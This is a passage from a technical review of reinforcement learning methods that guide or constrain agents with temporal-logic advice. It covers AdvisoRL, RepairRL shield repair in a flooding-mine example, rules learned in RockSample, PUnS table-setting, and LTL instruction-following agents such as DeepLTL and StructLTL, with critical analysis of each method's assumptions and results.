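Neider and colleagues also tested AdvisoRL with incorrect advice. They report in just two sentences, without figures, that the algorithm quickly eliminated the advice and converged to an optimal policy. They don't describe the advice, even though how long it takes to refute advice depends heavily on what it forbids. The agent would probably soon drop wrong advice to avoid a square in the middle of the office, but it might take a long time to drop wrong advice to visit a square near the best route.

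The follow-up by Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues gives slightly more evidence. They replaced the human adviser with a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which wrote the advice automaton for a simulated car. In one case, the automaton required the car to pass an intersection J before its destination, although the true reward machine rewarded any route. When a rewarded trace contradicted the automaton, the program added the trace to the prompt and asked the language model for a new automaton, which no longer mentioned J. Averaged over five runs, the car learned faster than without advice, even though the first automaton was wrong.

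They also tried a version that does not ask for replacement advice, which they say might take longer to converge when the original advice is wrong. So some of the gain in the first version came from getting better advice, not just from dropping the bad advice. The agent can make only a fixed number of requests, after which it learns without advice. Their proof shows that the agent converges even if the language model gives the worst possible answer every time.

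### When the learner assumes the advice is true

A learner can save more effort if it never checks the advice. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) studies a program that infers an automaton by asking a teacher questions instead of acting in an environment. The program can ask whether the target automaton accepts a particular sequence, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Each answer may take a lot of effort, for example if the teacher is a real system that has to run a test.

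The advice consists of rules for rewriting sequences. A typical rule would be that closing a connection twice has the same effect as closing it once. If the program already has the answer for a sequence with one "close", it infers the answer for the same sequence with two instead of asking the teacher. It also checks every proposed automaton against the rules before submitting it. In experiments, this substantially reduced the number of questions.

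Fica and Otop expect the advice to be incomplete but require it to be true, and they warn that wrong advice can prevent the program from learning the target. Suppose the system actually reports an error when someone closes a connection twice. The correct automaton breaks the rule, so the program never submits it to the teacher. The program also doesn't ask about the second "close" if it can infer the answer from the rule, so the teacher may never be able to correct that answer.

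AdvisoRL uses advice to choose among hypotheses, but the agent records whatever reward the environment gives. If the agent reaches c by way of b and d, it earns the 100 whether or not the advice allowed it. The saving is smaller because the agent still has to gather all its rewards by acting, but this also allows a single episode to overturn the advice.

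## When the environment changes and the rule does not

AdvisoRL can delete advice that experience contradicts because the agent can still learn from its rewards. People usually put a rule into a shield because they want no violations at all, so deleting the rule is seldom a good response to a changed environment. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, describe RepairRL, which rewrites the rule while the agent is running. For this to work, the person has to write down both what the agent must do and what the environment must be like for the agent to be able to do it.

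### Assumptions and guarantees

The main example is a pump that keeps a coal mine from flooding. Sensors report high water and methane, and at each step the agent decides whether to run the pump. Running the pump when methane is present could cause an explosion.

| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | `always (highwater implies next pump)` | When the water is high, pump at the next step |
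| Guarantee 2 | `always (methane implies next not pump)` | When there is methane, don't pump at the next step |
| Assumption 1 | `always (two steps of pumping implies next not highwater)` | Two steps of pumping bring the water down |
| Assumption 2 | `always not (highwater and methane)` | High water and methane never occur together |

The specification is an implication: if the assumptions are true, the guarantees are true. It is *realisable* if the agent has a strategy that satisfies the guarantees whatever the environment does within the assumptions. This specification is realisable because at most one of the two sensors is on at a time.

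But Assumption 2 is a claim about the mine, and it may be false. If both sensors come on, the assumption fails. An implication with a false "if" part is true, so the agent then satisfies the specification whatever it does, even if it runs the pump while methane is present. Dropping the assumption and requiring both guarantees doesn't help, because the pump would have to be both on and off at the next step.

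Read literally, the implication would also let an agent ignore its guarantees today if it were sure that an assumption would fail tomorrow. Synthesis programs, which build controllers from specifications, therefore use a stricter reading. Under the definition in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026), the agent must keep its `always` guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its `always` assumptions. After a violation, this reading also requires nothing of the agent.

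GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", is a fragment of LTL for specifications of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the agent meets these guarantees". The assumptions and guarantees can each include starting conditions, `always` formulas relating one step to the next, and `always eventually` goals. Building a controller from an arbitrary LTL formula can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length. For GR(1), the time grows only polynomially with the size of the game between agent and environment, so a program may be able to rebuild a shield during operation.

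The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues enforce only safety formulas. Because RepairRL also has `always eventually` goals, its shield also blocks any action after which the agent could no longer be sure of reaching them, though it doesn't make the agent pursue them.

### The repair loop

RepairRL goes through these steps when an assumption fails:

1. A checker compares each new observation with the assumptions. If both sensors are on, Assumption 2 is false, and the program pauses the agent.
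2. A learning program looks for weaker assumptions that allow everything observed so far. In the mine, the simplest repair is to delete Assumption 2.
3. A synthesis program tests whether the original guarantees are realisable under the new assumptions. If they are, it builds a new shield and the guarantees stay as they were.
4. If they aren't, the synthesis program returns a *counter-strategy*, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program weakens the guarantees until this no longer counts as a violation, and the test starts again.

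In the mine, the environment can force a violation of the guarantees by producing high water and methane together. The repair changes Guarantee 1 to `always ((highwater and not methane) implies next pump)`, so the pump stays off while there is methane and starts after the methane clears if the water is still high.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new assumptions allow what was observed, that the new specification is realisable, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees have become stronger. Because of the last property, the program can only take requirements away, so if the environment later returns to normal, no further repair will restore a guarantee that an earlier one deleted.

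The checker can't refute every kind of assumption. In one variant of the mine problem, the agent must also ensure that high water always eventually clears. That is impossible if the methane never clears, so the specification assumes that the mine is always eventually free of methane for two steps in a row. However long the agent has waited, the methane might still clear later, so the checker can only warn the engineers that the assumption looks doubtful.

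### Between the violation and the repair

No formal guarantee protects the agent in the interval. Georgescu and colleagues pause the agent because, as they acknowledge, the old guarantees may lapse at the moment of the violation, and keeping the old shield could soon cause an accident.

A pause works well in a simulator, where the environment can be paused too, but a real mine would keep filling with water. Both guarantees in the mine concern the next step, so the program has one step to finish the repair before the contradiction takes effect. At the highest inflow in the simulation, two units per step, the water would rise from the alarm level of 10 to the maximum of 18 in four steps. Georgescu and colleagues consider the method fast enough for use during deployment, but warn that the exchange between the learning and synthesis programs could become a bottleneck if specifications are large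 or need frequent repair.

### Experiments in a mine and a submarine

In the mine experiment, the agents trained for 200,000 steps in an environment where high water and methane never coincided, and were then tested in one where the two could occur together. Electricity cost four times as much at some times as at others, and agents lost a point for each step with high water, so they could benefit from pumping early while power was cheap. The learning agents used DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network. The results are averages over ten training runs, each followed by 20 test episodes in the changed mine.

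| Agent | Reward in the changed mine | Episodes that satisfied the repaired guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN with a shield for only one guarantee (two versions) | −669 and −814 | 0% |
| DQN with a fixed shield for both guarantees | −747 | 0% |
| DQN with RepairRL | −765 | 100% |
| Controller built from the original specification, no learning | −821 | 0% |
| Controller built from the repaired specification, no learning | −1,018 | 100% |

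(The paper's list of shields and its discussion of the results disagree about which single guarantee each of the two partial shields enforced.)

When the fixed shield could not satisfy both guarantees, it allowed whatever action the agent had chosen. RepairRL earned 18 points less than this shield, a difference small enough to be noise, and satisfied the repaired guarantees in every episode. The repaired controller without learning satisfied them too, but earned about 250 points less. The shield only rules out actions, and the agent can learn when to pump within those limits.

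The last column calls for some caution because it measures success by the formulas that the repair is meant to produce. It shows that the new shield enforces the new rules, but not that a mine operator would have chosen those rules.

The second experiment used a modified version of *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and must return to the surface for oxygen. The specification was written for a submarine that uses one unit of oxygen per step, but during the tests the rate doubled once the supply had fallen to 48 units. Agents with no shield or with the original shield ran out of oxygen in every test episode, and a cruder fixed shield based only on the oxygen level failed in about 99% of them. The agent with RepairRL never ran out. Its reward still fell from about 225 in training to 59, compared with 76 for an agent whose shield had allowed for the faster rate from the start. Georgescu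 and colleagues suggest that the agents had memorised routes that no longer suited the game.

Never running out of oxygen is a weak test by itself, since a submarine that stayed at the surface would pass it. Agents trained with CPO and PPOLag, two unshielded methods that learn to limit a safety cost, also kept oxygen above zero at every step, before and after the change.

The rate also doubled at a point where the submarine could always still surface. A dive starts with 64 units of oxygen, and the submarine moves four units of depth per step. With 48 units of oxygen left, it has been diving for about 16 steps, so it is at most about 64 deep and needs about 32 units of oxygen to surface at the new rate. If the rate instead doubled when the submarine was at the bottom, 92 deep, with 30 units of oxygen left, it would need 46 to surface. The original shield allows this position because surfacing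 at the old rate takes only 23. Georgescu and colleagues infer from their theorem that the agent's current state always lies in the new winning region, so the agent can carry on safely. In this case, either the repair gives up the rule about oxygen or the inference is wrong.

### What a repair may throw away

The *Seaquest* repair kept the rule about oxygen and removed two diver-rescue goals because two of the divers were too deep to reach. At two units per step, a full supply lasts 32 steps, enough to go down to about 64 and return, and the divers are at depths of 24, 44, 68 and 92. A person might well have made the same choice, but in RepairRL nobody approves a repair before it takes effect. Georgescu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because nobody has to step in when an assumption fails. The system records which assumption failed and what it changed, so an engineer can at least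 find out afterwards.

The mine example shows why approval may matter. A repair could weaken either guarantee for the case where high water and methane coincide. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the high-water guarantee, "assuming" that pumping in methane is highly dangerous. Nothing in the formulas indicates that an explosion is worse than a flood, though that is common sense. In the follow-up, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel use the same mine to argue that a program working only with the logic has no sound basis for discarding either repair. Their method therefore returns both, and a person who knows the domain chooses between them.

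A repair can also delete a requirement unnecessarily. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel found this problem in the 2023 method by Buckworth and colleagues that RepairRL builds on. Their example is a controller that gives two devices access to a shared data bus. It must eventually grant every request, never give both devices access at once, and grant nothing while the bus is locked. The specification included the assumption that the bus is never locked. When the bus did lock, the older method deleted that assumption. Without it, the bus could stay locked forever, and the controller could not obey the locking rule and still grant every request, so the method also deleted the locking rule.

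Assuming that the bus always eventually unlocks would have been enough. The controller could then wait, and every rule could be kept. The older method could not find this formula because it did not consider replacing "always" with "always eventually". It could have found another repair that preserved all the rules, but it stopped at the first one that worked. RepairRL is supposed to try mild changes to the guarantees before drastic ones, but this ordering comes too late if the program has already weakened the assumptions more than necessary.

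The 2026 method searches more widely. It can add a condition to the "if" side of a formula (as in the mine), add an alternative to the "then" side, or require something to hold eventually instead of now. In five case studies, it found repairs that preserved all the original guarantees, but those guarantees now depend on new assumptions that may be false. Seeing the bus lock once doesn't establish that it will always unlock. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel themselves warn that engineers may choose assumptions because they make a specification realisable rather than because they describe the environment. A program that searches for realisable specifications could make the same mistake.

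A user can limit the damage by marking some formulas as unchangeable. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024), the repair may change assumptions about the effects of the robot's own skills, but not assumptions marked as "hard". Marking guarantees in the same way would let the mine's owner protect the rule about methane. Another approach, used in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026), never weakens the specification, but searches for a more detailed one that can be satisfied only if the original is satisfied too. This can help when an instruction is too vague to learn from, and it preserves every requirement. But it can't fix an impossible instruction, because anything that satisfied the new version would also have to satisfy the old one.

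### Rules that have become unnecessary

RepairRL responds to changes that make a rule harder to obey. It would probably never correct a rule that has become unnecessary, such as `(not door) until key` after somebody removes the lock from the red door. If the user did not write down that the door is locked, removing the lock violates no assumption. If the user did write it down, the agent could refute it only by trying the door without the key, which the shield prevents. Even if the checker detected the missing lock in some other way, the program would weaken the assumption, find that the agent can still obey the rule, and leave the rule in place.

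The same thing would happen if the submarine's oxygen began to last twice as long. The checker would detect the new rate, and the repaired assumption would allow both rates. The shield would still be designed for the worse one, so the submarine would keep surfacing earlier than it needs to.

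## Advice inferred from demonstrations and held with a degree of confidence

In the studies so far, a person or a language model wrote the agent's starting formula. Many people can't write temporal logic but can do the task, or can at least tell a good attempt from a bad one. A program can infer a formula from their demonstrations or judgments, but more than one formula always fits. If a person lays the plates before the forks every time a robot watches, the order may be a rule or a coincidence. These methods therefore usually give each inferred formula a number that expresses how far the agent should trust it.

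### Rules learned from runs in RockSample

Skaisgiris, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Learning Symbolic Temporal Advice for Guiding Reinforcement Learning*, test the idea in RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover crosses a square grid containing several rocks, without knowing which ones are valuable. It can move in four directions, sample a rock, or check any rock with a noisy sensor whose reliability depends on the distance to the rock. Sampling a valuable rock earns 20 points, sampling a worthless one loses 20, and leaving the grid earns 10.

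Their program uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Each example is a complete run. Runs with a high total reward must satisfy the formula, and runs with a low total must not. The program learns one formula for each type of action, returns the shortest one that fits, and reports any runs that it fails to cover. (In a master's thesis, Skaisgiris (2025), in *Inductive Learning of Temporal Advice Formulae for Guiding Planners*, had already used learned temporal advice to help planning programs.)

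The formulas can contain conditions such as "the rover checks a rock at a distance greater than 0" or "this rock is more than 50% likely to be valuable". These conditions don't mention coordinates, so a rule learned on a small grid also makes sense on a large one.

### From accuracy to a weight

Each formula then becomes an automaton. The program tests the formula on runs that it did not use for learning, and the share it classifies correctly, ρ, serves as the confidence in that formula. For every available action, the program looks at the automaton state that the action would lead to and counts the edges D between that state and acceptance. The automaton gives the action the weight

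$$w = \begin{cases} \rho\,\gamma^{D} & \text{if acceptance is still reachable} \\ 1-\rho & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. An action's total weight is the sum over all the automata. In the room with the key and the nails, with ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the weights would be:

| Formula | Move | Edges left | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, then door (no key yet) | onto an ordinary square | 2 | 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.729 |
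| Key, then door (no key yet) | onto the key | 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Avoid nails | onto an ordinary square | 0 | 0.9 |
| Avoid nails | onto a nail | acceptance unreachable | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |

When the agent explores, it picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. If the only advice is to avoid nails and one of the four moves leads onto a nail, the agent picks that move with probability 0.1/2.8, or about 4%, instead of 25%. The advice about the key helps much less because D counts edges in the automaton, not squares on the floor, so a step towards the key and a step away from it both have weight 0.729. The R-MAX method solved this problem by estimating the distance to the key, but this method has no such estimate.

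When the agent exploits what it has learned, it multiplies each estimate Q(s, a) by 1 + εw before comparing actions, or divides by that number if the estimate is negative. The exploration probability ε falls steadily during training. Suppose the agent rates stepping on a nail at 10, with w = 0.1, and walking around it at 9, with w = 0.9. With ε = 0.5, the scaled values are 10.5 and 13.05, so the agent walks around the nail. With ε = 0.05, they are 10.05 and 9.41, so it steps on the nail. The advice therefore has less influence as training proceeds, although a slight bias remains if ε stops above zero. As described, the scaling affects the choice of action but doesn't change the stored estimates.

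The confidence ρ stays fixed during training. AdvisoRL deletes a formula that the rewards contradict, but here a bad rule keeps its weight relative to the good ones until the influence of all the rules has faded.

### Six rules that amount to one

The demonstrations were consistent with a policy that Skaisgiris and colleagues wrote by hand, which never checks a rock from a distance. In words, the program learned these rules:

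| Action | Learned rule |
|---|---|
| check | Never check a rock from a distance. |
| down | If you will ever check a rock from a distance, always move down. |
| left | Never "move left until you check a rock from a distance". |
| up, right | Move up (or right) until you no longer check rocks from a distance. |
| sample | If you will ever check a rock from a distance, sample a rock now if it is more than 50% likely to be valuable. |

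They report 100% accuracy on the held-out runs and no exceptions in training, apart from 18 exceptions to the rule for sampling.

The rule for moving down looks absurd, but it is easy to see why it scored so well. Write `far_check` for "the rover checks a rock from a distance". The rule is then

`(eventually far_check) implies (always down)`

The rover takes exactly one action per step, so a step with a distant check is not a move down. Any run that contains a distant check makes `always down` false and violates the rule. A run without one satisfies the rule wherever the rover goes, because the "if" part is false. The rule is therefore equivalent to `always not far_check` and contains no information about when to move down.

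The other rules about movement are also equivalent to a ban on distant checks, on their most natural reading. "Move left until you check from a distance" is true at any step where the rover makes such a check, because "until" doesn't require any left moves first. A rule that forbids it at every step therefore forbids the check. A rover that moves up until its distant checks are over never makes one, since a move up isn't a check. Only the sampling rule differs, because some runs can satisfy it despite a distant check. If the program learned all six rules from the same runs, the 18 exceptions must be low-reward runs that do so.

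Skaisgiris and colleagues point out that the rules encode the demonstrator's habit in several temporal forms. This affects the meaning of the accuracy figure, which measures how well a formula separates good runs from bad ones, while the agent uses it as a measure of how well the formula chooses between actions. A formula can separate the runs perfectly and still be useless for choosing actions. For example, the learning task required a formula about moving down, and the shortest solution was to attach "move down" to the one condition that already separated the runs.

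Adding up the weights also counts the same piece of evidence several times. A score of 100% has a drastic effect, because 1 − ρ is then 0. Five of the rules give a distant check no weight, so what looks like a mild preference almost bans the agent from making one when it explores. The agent can still make one when exploiting, but only if its estimates favour it. If the demonstrator's habit is poor, the agent will therefore have trouble finding out. The habit may well be poor, since an imperfect reading from across the grid might save the rover a trip to a worthless rock. Held-out runs from the same demonstrator can't reveal that the habit is poor, because they show the same habit.

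### Results on three grid sizes

Skaisgiris and colleagues compared an agent using the learned temporal advice with plain Q-learning on grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 15 by 15, averaging over five maps and eight random seeds. The agent with advice did best on all three sizes, and rules learned on smaller maps worked on larger ones. The advantage was greatest on the larger grids, where plain Q-learning did not reach the best possible reward within one to two million training steps.

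Two other kinds of learned advice did worse than no advice. One consisted of rules about the present moment only, and the other of instructions to continue an action over several steps. Skaisgiris and colleagues call the result surprising because both kinds had helped planning programs in earlier work.

They take the comparison as evidence for temporal advice in particular. This is less certain because one of the six rules, "never check from a distance", requires no memory of earlier events. The benefit may come mostly from having fewer actions to try. With eight rocks, for example, the rover has 13 possible actions (four moves, one sample and eight checks), so an agent that explores at random spends about 62% of its exploratory actions on checks. Banning distant checks leaves it with five or six actions. They report no test of an agent given only that rule, which would show whether the other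 five add anything.

The reported experiments also include no test with deliberately wrong rules. All the advice came from a competent demonstrator, so the experiments show that the agent can benefit from good rules, but not how quickly it would recover from a wrong rule that scored 100%.

### A probability for each formula

In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, by Shah, Li and Shah (2019), the robot keeps a set of candidate formulas, each with a probability of being the true one. The formulas specify the task itself, so no reward can correct them, and the robot has to decide how to act when they conflict.

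The probabilities come from an inference method that the group had published earlier. Each candidate formula is a conjunction of clauses about things to avoid, things to bring about eventually, and the order in which to do them. The method scores the candidates by how well they explain each demonstration. If a demonstration satisfies two candidates, the method favors the stricter one, because a person without that rule in mind would be less likely to comply with it by accident. A satisfied candidate with n clauses receives a factor of 2ⁿ, and a violated candidate receives a very small factor.

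Suppose two candidate formulas are the same except that one adds "place the plate before the bowl". Each demonstration with the plate first doubles the odds in favour of the stricter formula, so five such demonstrations multiply the odds by 32. This is reasonable if a person without the rule would have chosen the order at random each time. If the person always starts with the plate out of habit, the program becomes confident of a rule that doesn't exist.

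Shah and colleagues propose four criteria for acting on such a set of candidates:

- *Most likely*: satisfy the single most probable formula and ignore the others.
- *Maximum coverage*: satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- *Minimum regret*: add the probabilities of the formulas that the run satisfies, subtract those of the formulas it violates, and make the result as high as possible.
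- *Chance constrained*: choose a tolerated risk δ, keep the most probable formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, drop the rest, and apply the previous rule to those that remain.

Under minimum regret, a run's score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the total probability of the formulas that the run satisfies. The robot therefore picks the run that is most likely to be acceptable.

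Their example has a start square and four corners, T0, W0, W1 and W2. All three candidate formulas say to avoid T0. The first adds a visit to W0 and has probability 0.4, the second a visit to W1 (0.25), and the third a visit to W2 (0.35). With δ = 0.3, the chance-constrained robot keeps the first and third formulas, since 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.75 is above 0.7. The scores of three possible runs, none of which enters T0, are then:

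| Corners visited | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W0 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| W0 and W2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| W0, W1 and W2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

The trained agents behaved accordingly. Those trained under "most likely" always visited W0 but only sometimes visited the other two corners. Those trained under coverage and regret visited all three corners, in every possible order. The chance-constrained agent always visited W0 and W2, but not always W1.

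Coverage and regret agree here because one run can satisfy every formula. They differ in another example with three formulas. Two, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, each require a different one of the corners W0 and W1 and forbid W2. The third, with probability 0.8, requires W2. The coverage criterion sends the agent to W0 and W1, which satisfies two of the three formulas, although there is only a 20% chance that either is the true one. Minimum regret sends it to W2, which scores 0.6, while visiting W0 and W1 scores −0.6. Shah and colleagues recommend coverage when the formulas come from different experts who all deserve some consideration, and regret when the formulas are competing guesses about one person's intention.

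### Setting a table

In the practical test, a robot arm set a table with eight objects. The dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl form a stack, so the arm must place them in that order, but it can place the other five objects at any time. This allows 8!/3! = 6,720 correct orders. From 30 demonstrations, the inference program produced 25 candidate formulas, of which the true one was the fourth most probable.

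Shah and colleagues trained an agent under each criterion except coverage, then ran it 20 times on the real robot and 20,000 times in simulation:

| Criterion | Formulas used | Successes on the robot | Violations in simulation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 20 of 20 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 20 of 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 20 of 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
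| Most likely | 1 | 12 of 20 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the ordering rules, so the agent that relied on it got the stack wrong in about half of its runs, as one would expect if it ordered two of the objects at random. The incomplete advice led to these errors because the agent had no other reward from which to learn the missing rule.

With δ = 0.3, the agent kept only the three most probable formulas and dropped the true one. It still made only 13 mistakes in 20,000 runs. Presumably the three formulas together contained all the ordering rules that mattered. Formulas that are each slightly wrong can make up for one another's omissions, as long as they don't all omit the same rule.

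Keeping many candidate formulas doesn't protect the agent from rules that are too strict. The minimum-regret agent used about 29% of the correct orders, compared with about 73% for the agent with δ = 0.3, because it tried to satisfy every rule the demonstrators might have meant. Shah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between risk and creativity. Using all 25 formulas also takes more computation, since their automaton had 3,025 states, compared with 193 for the most probable formula alone.

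Obeying an unnecessary rule adds almost no work when the rule only concerns which dish to place next. It would add more if the robot had to cross the building. None of the four criteria accounts for this extra work, and the discount factor does so only indirectly. With γ = 0.95, as in the example with the corners, satisfying a formula of probability 0.05 raises the minimum-regret score from 0.9 to 1, which is worth a delay of two steps but not three.

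### Asking the teacher

An agent that satisfies every plausible candidate never discovers which of them were unnecessary. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, let the robot ask. Suppose it has two candidates. Both say never to place the fork and to place the bowl eventually, and the stricter one, with probability 0.3, adds that the plate must come before the bowl. A cautious robot places the plate and then the bowl, although there is a 70% chance that the plate is irrelevant. (The paper states the relation between the two formulas the wrong way round. Any run that satisfies the stricter one also satisfies the other.)

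The robot places only the bowl, which has a 70% chance of being acceptable, and asks the teacher for a verdict. A "yes" makes the stricter formula very improbable, and a "no" makes the more permissive one very improbable. The teacher's verdict on the cautious run would be uninformative because that run satisfies both formulas, and so would a verdict on placing the fork, which violates both. In general, the robot performs the run whose chance of being acceptable is closest to 50%.

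The researchers compared this with learning from demonstrations alone in 200 simulated tasks for each number of questions from one to six, giving both learners the same total number of runs. Both ended up about equally confident, but the learner that asked questions inferred formulas closer to the correct ones. For the other learner, more demonstrations had raised confidence without correcting the formula. The researchers suggest that this is a form of confirmation bias, in which repeated similar demonstrations favour an over-strict formula, as with the person who always starts with the plate.

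In a user study, 27 people each gave a robot two demonstrations of how to set a table and then judged three runs that the robot chose to show them. The robot then made no mistakes in its test runs for any of them, but its most probable formula was the true one for only 16 of the 27. Correct test runs are weak evidence that a robot has learned the true formula, because a robot with unnecessary rules also sets the table correctly. In one version of the task the fork and knife were optional, and a robot whose formula required them would have passed.

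The method assumes that every demonstration is acceptable and every verdict correct. If the teacher puts the bowl down first by mistake, the true formula receives the very small factor given to violated candidates and may be nearly ruled out. Unlike a formula that AdvisoRL has deleted, it stays on the list, so later evidence can restore it.

### Opinions about places

An adviser can also state uncertainty directly. In Dagenais and David (2024), *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the adviser rates squares of a frozen lake from −2 (a hole, for example) to +2 (the goal), and each rating has an uncertainty between 0 and 1. The program merges the ratings into the agent's starting policy. A rating of −2 with uncertainty 0.5 lowers the probability of stepping onto that square from 25% to about 16%. This advice is about single states, so it can't express "the key before the door" unless the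 state already records whether the agent has the key. Over 10,000 episodes, an agent without advice reached the goal about 600 times. An agent given a person's ratings of a tenth of the squares reached it about 8,900 times at uncertainty 0 and about 1,900 times at uncertainty 0.8. A later version of the experiment, in Dagenais and David (2025), *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, found no statistically significant benefit at uncertainties of 0.6 and above.

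In both experiments, the advisers knew the map and the researchers attached different uncertainties to the same ratings, so the results show what an agent loses by doubting good advice. Neither study tested deliberately wrong advice, where doubt should help. The researchers' fusion formula also has the same weakness as the 100% scores in RockSample. A rating of −2 with no uncertainty gives the step onto that square a starting probability of exactly 0, so if the adviser has mistaken the goal for a hole, the agent cannot begin to discover the mistake.

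## Agents trained to carry out any formula

The table-setting robot learned one task and would have needed retraining for another. Other researchers train a single neural network on many random instructions, so that a user can later give the agent a formula that wasn't in its training as its whole task, and the agent can act on it immediately.

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues published a method for teaching one agent several LTL tasks together. In 2021, Vaezipoor and colleagues published LTL2Action, which feeds the formula into the network and rewrites it after every step, so that "the key, then the door" becomes `eventually door` once the agent has been at the key. Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, point out the main drawback, which is that the network has to learn from experience what "until" and "eventually"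 mean. Newer methods use an automaton to handle the meaning of these operators.

### From a formula to a list of conditions

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) also covers tasks that never end, such as patrolling between two rooms. These tasks produce traces with no last step, so *DeepLTL* uses a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts a trace if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For formulas such as `eventually always door`, the automaton also has jumps that the agent can take without moving. By taking one, the agent commits to staying at the door from then on.

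DeepLTL goes from formula to action in five steps:

1. A program builds the Büchi automaton.
2. Starting from the automaton's current state, a search lists the paths to a loop that contains an accepting state. Going round such a loop for ever satisfies the formula. For a task that can be finished, the loop is a single state that the automaton need never leave.
3. The program turns each path into a *reach-avoid sequence*, a list of what the agent must bring about and what it must avoid at each stage.
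4. A neural network encodes the sequence as a vector of numbers. The policy receives this vector together with the agent's observation, and picks an action.
5. If there are several sequences, the agent follows the one with the highest estimated value. When the automaton changes state, the program goes back to step 2.

Write δ(q, a) for the state that the automaton enters from q on reading label a. For stage i of a path, the labels to reach and to avoid are

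$$A_i^+ = \{a : \delta(q_i,a) = q_{i+1}\} \qquad\qquad A_i^- = \{a : \delta(q_i,a) \notin \{q_i, q_{i+1}\}\}$$

For "get the key and then go to the door, and avoid nails", in a room where no two of these share a square, the sequence is:

| Stage | Labels to reach | Labels to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| no key yet | `{key}` | `{nail}` |
| key, no door yet | `{door}` | `{nail}` |
| done (repeats for ever) | any label without `nail` | `{nail}` |

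The network receives only sequences like this one, so it trains on random sequences and never needs a formula. Because it receives the whole sequence, it can choose a key on the way to the door over a closer one that isn't. The choice in step 5 helps with safety. If the task is to reach green or yellow without touching blue, and a blue region lies in front of the green one, the estimates should favour yellow.

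However, the agent may still reach the labels it is meant to avoid, which a shield would prevent. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step so that the agent prefers quick solutions, and they accept that this may slightly lower the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.94, a five-step route touches a nail one time in ten, and a ten-step route never does. With a reward of 1 on completion, the risky route is worth 0.9 × 0.94⁵ = 0.66 and the safe one 0.94¹⁰ = 0.54. Subtracting a full point for each violation lowers the risky route's value to 0.56, which is still higher than the safe route's.

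### Conditions built from parts

Sets of labels become unwieldy when many propositions can be true together. For example, if four propositions `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` can occur in any combination, an agent might complete a stage on any of `{a}`, `{a, b}`, `{a, d}` and `{a, b, d}`. DeepLTL gives the network all four labels as separate items. Giuri and colleagues instead give it the equivalent condition `a and not c`. With conditions in this form, a network that has learned to achieve `a` and `b` separately may achieve `a and b` the first time it is asked to.

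Finding the shortest equivalent condition is computationally hard in general, so the 2025 method searches a set of simple templates and takes the shortest match. A graph neural network encodes each condition by passing information along the branches of its syntax tree, and a recurrent network combines the encoded conditions in order.

Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) changed most of these parts in a later paper of the same title, which calls the method StructLTL. A standard algorithm from circuit design, Quine–McCluskey, now finds the minimal condition. Its output always has the form "(this and this) or (that and not that)", and the encoder copies this form:

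$$z = f_{\text{or}}\Big(\sum_i f_{\text{and}}\Big(\sum_j \Pi(e_{ij})\Big)\Big)$$

Here e_ij is a learned vector for the j-th proposition in the i-th bracket, Π transforms it if the proposition is negated, and f_and and f_or are small learned functions. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, `a and b` gets the same code as `b and a`.

The network then adjusts the code for the current stage based on later stages, giving less weight to those further off. This matters when one way of completing a stage prevents the agent from completing the next, for example if it enters a room to fetch something and the door locks behind it.

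StructLTL also avoids fewer labels than the definition above requires. Avoiding every label that leads off the chosen path can be too restrictive, since some of those labels do no harm, so StructLTL avoids only the ones that make the formula impossible to satisfy or that undo earlier progress.

An agent in training receives a reward of 1 for completing a random sequence and −1 for meeting a condition it should avoid. It starts with single, easy conditions and moves on when it succeeds often enough.

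### Tests on a chessboard, in coloured zones and in a warehouse

Giuri and colleagues first tested their method on a chessboard. The agent is the white king, and a proposition such as `queen` is true on the queen's square and on every square she attacks, so several can be true at once. A typical task is to reach a square attacked by the queen, then avoid the knight's squares until reaching one attacked by the rook. On seven sets of tasks that can be finished, their method succeeded in 74% to 99% of episodes, compared with 67% to 99% for DeepLTL. The largest gap was 83% versus 69%.

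On two of the three sets of endless tasks, the gap was much wider, at 86% against 40% and 77% against 36%. The method seems to have made training more likely to work at all. DeepLTL's 40% has a standard deviation of 49 points over five training runs, which is what two perfect runs and three complete failures would give. The 86% has a standard deviation of 28 points, consistent with four perfect runs and one at 30%.

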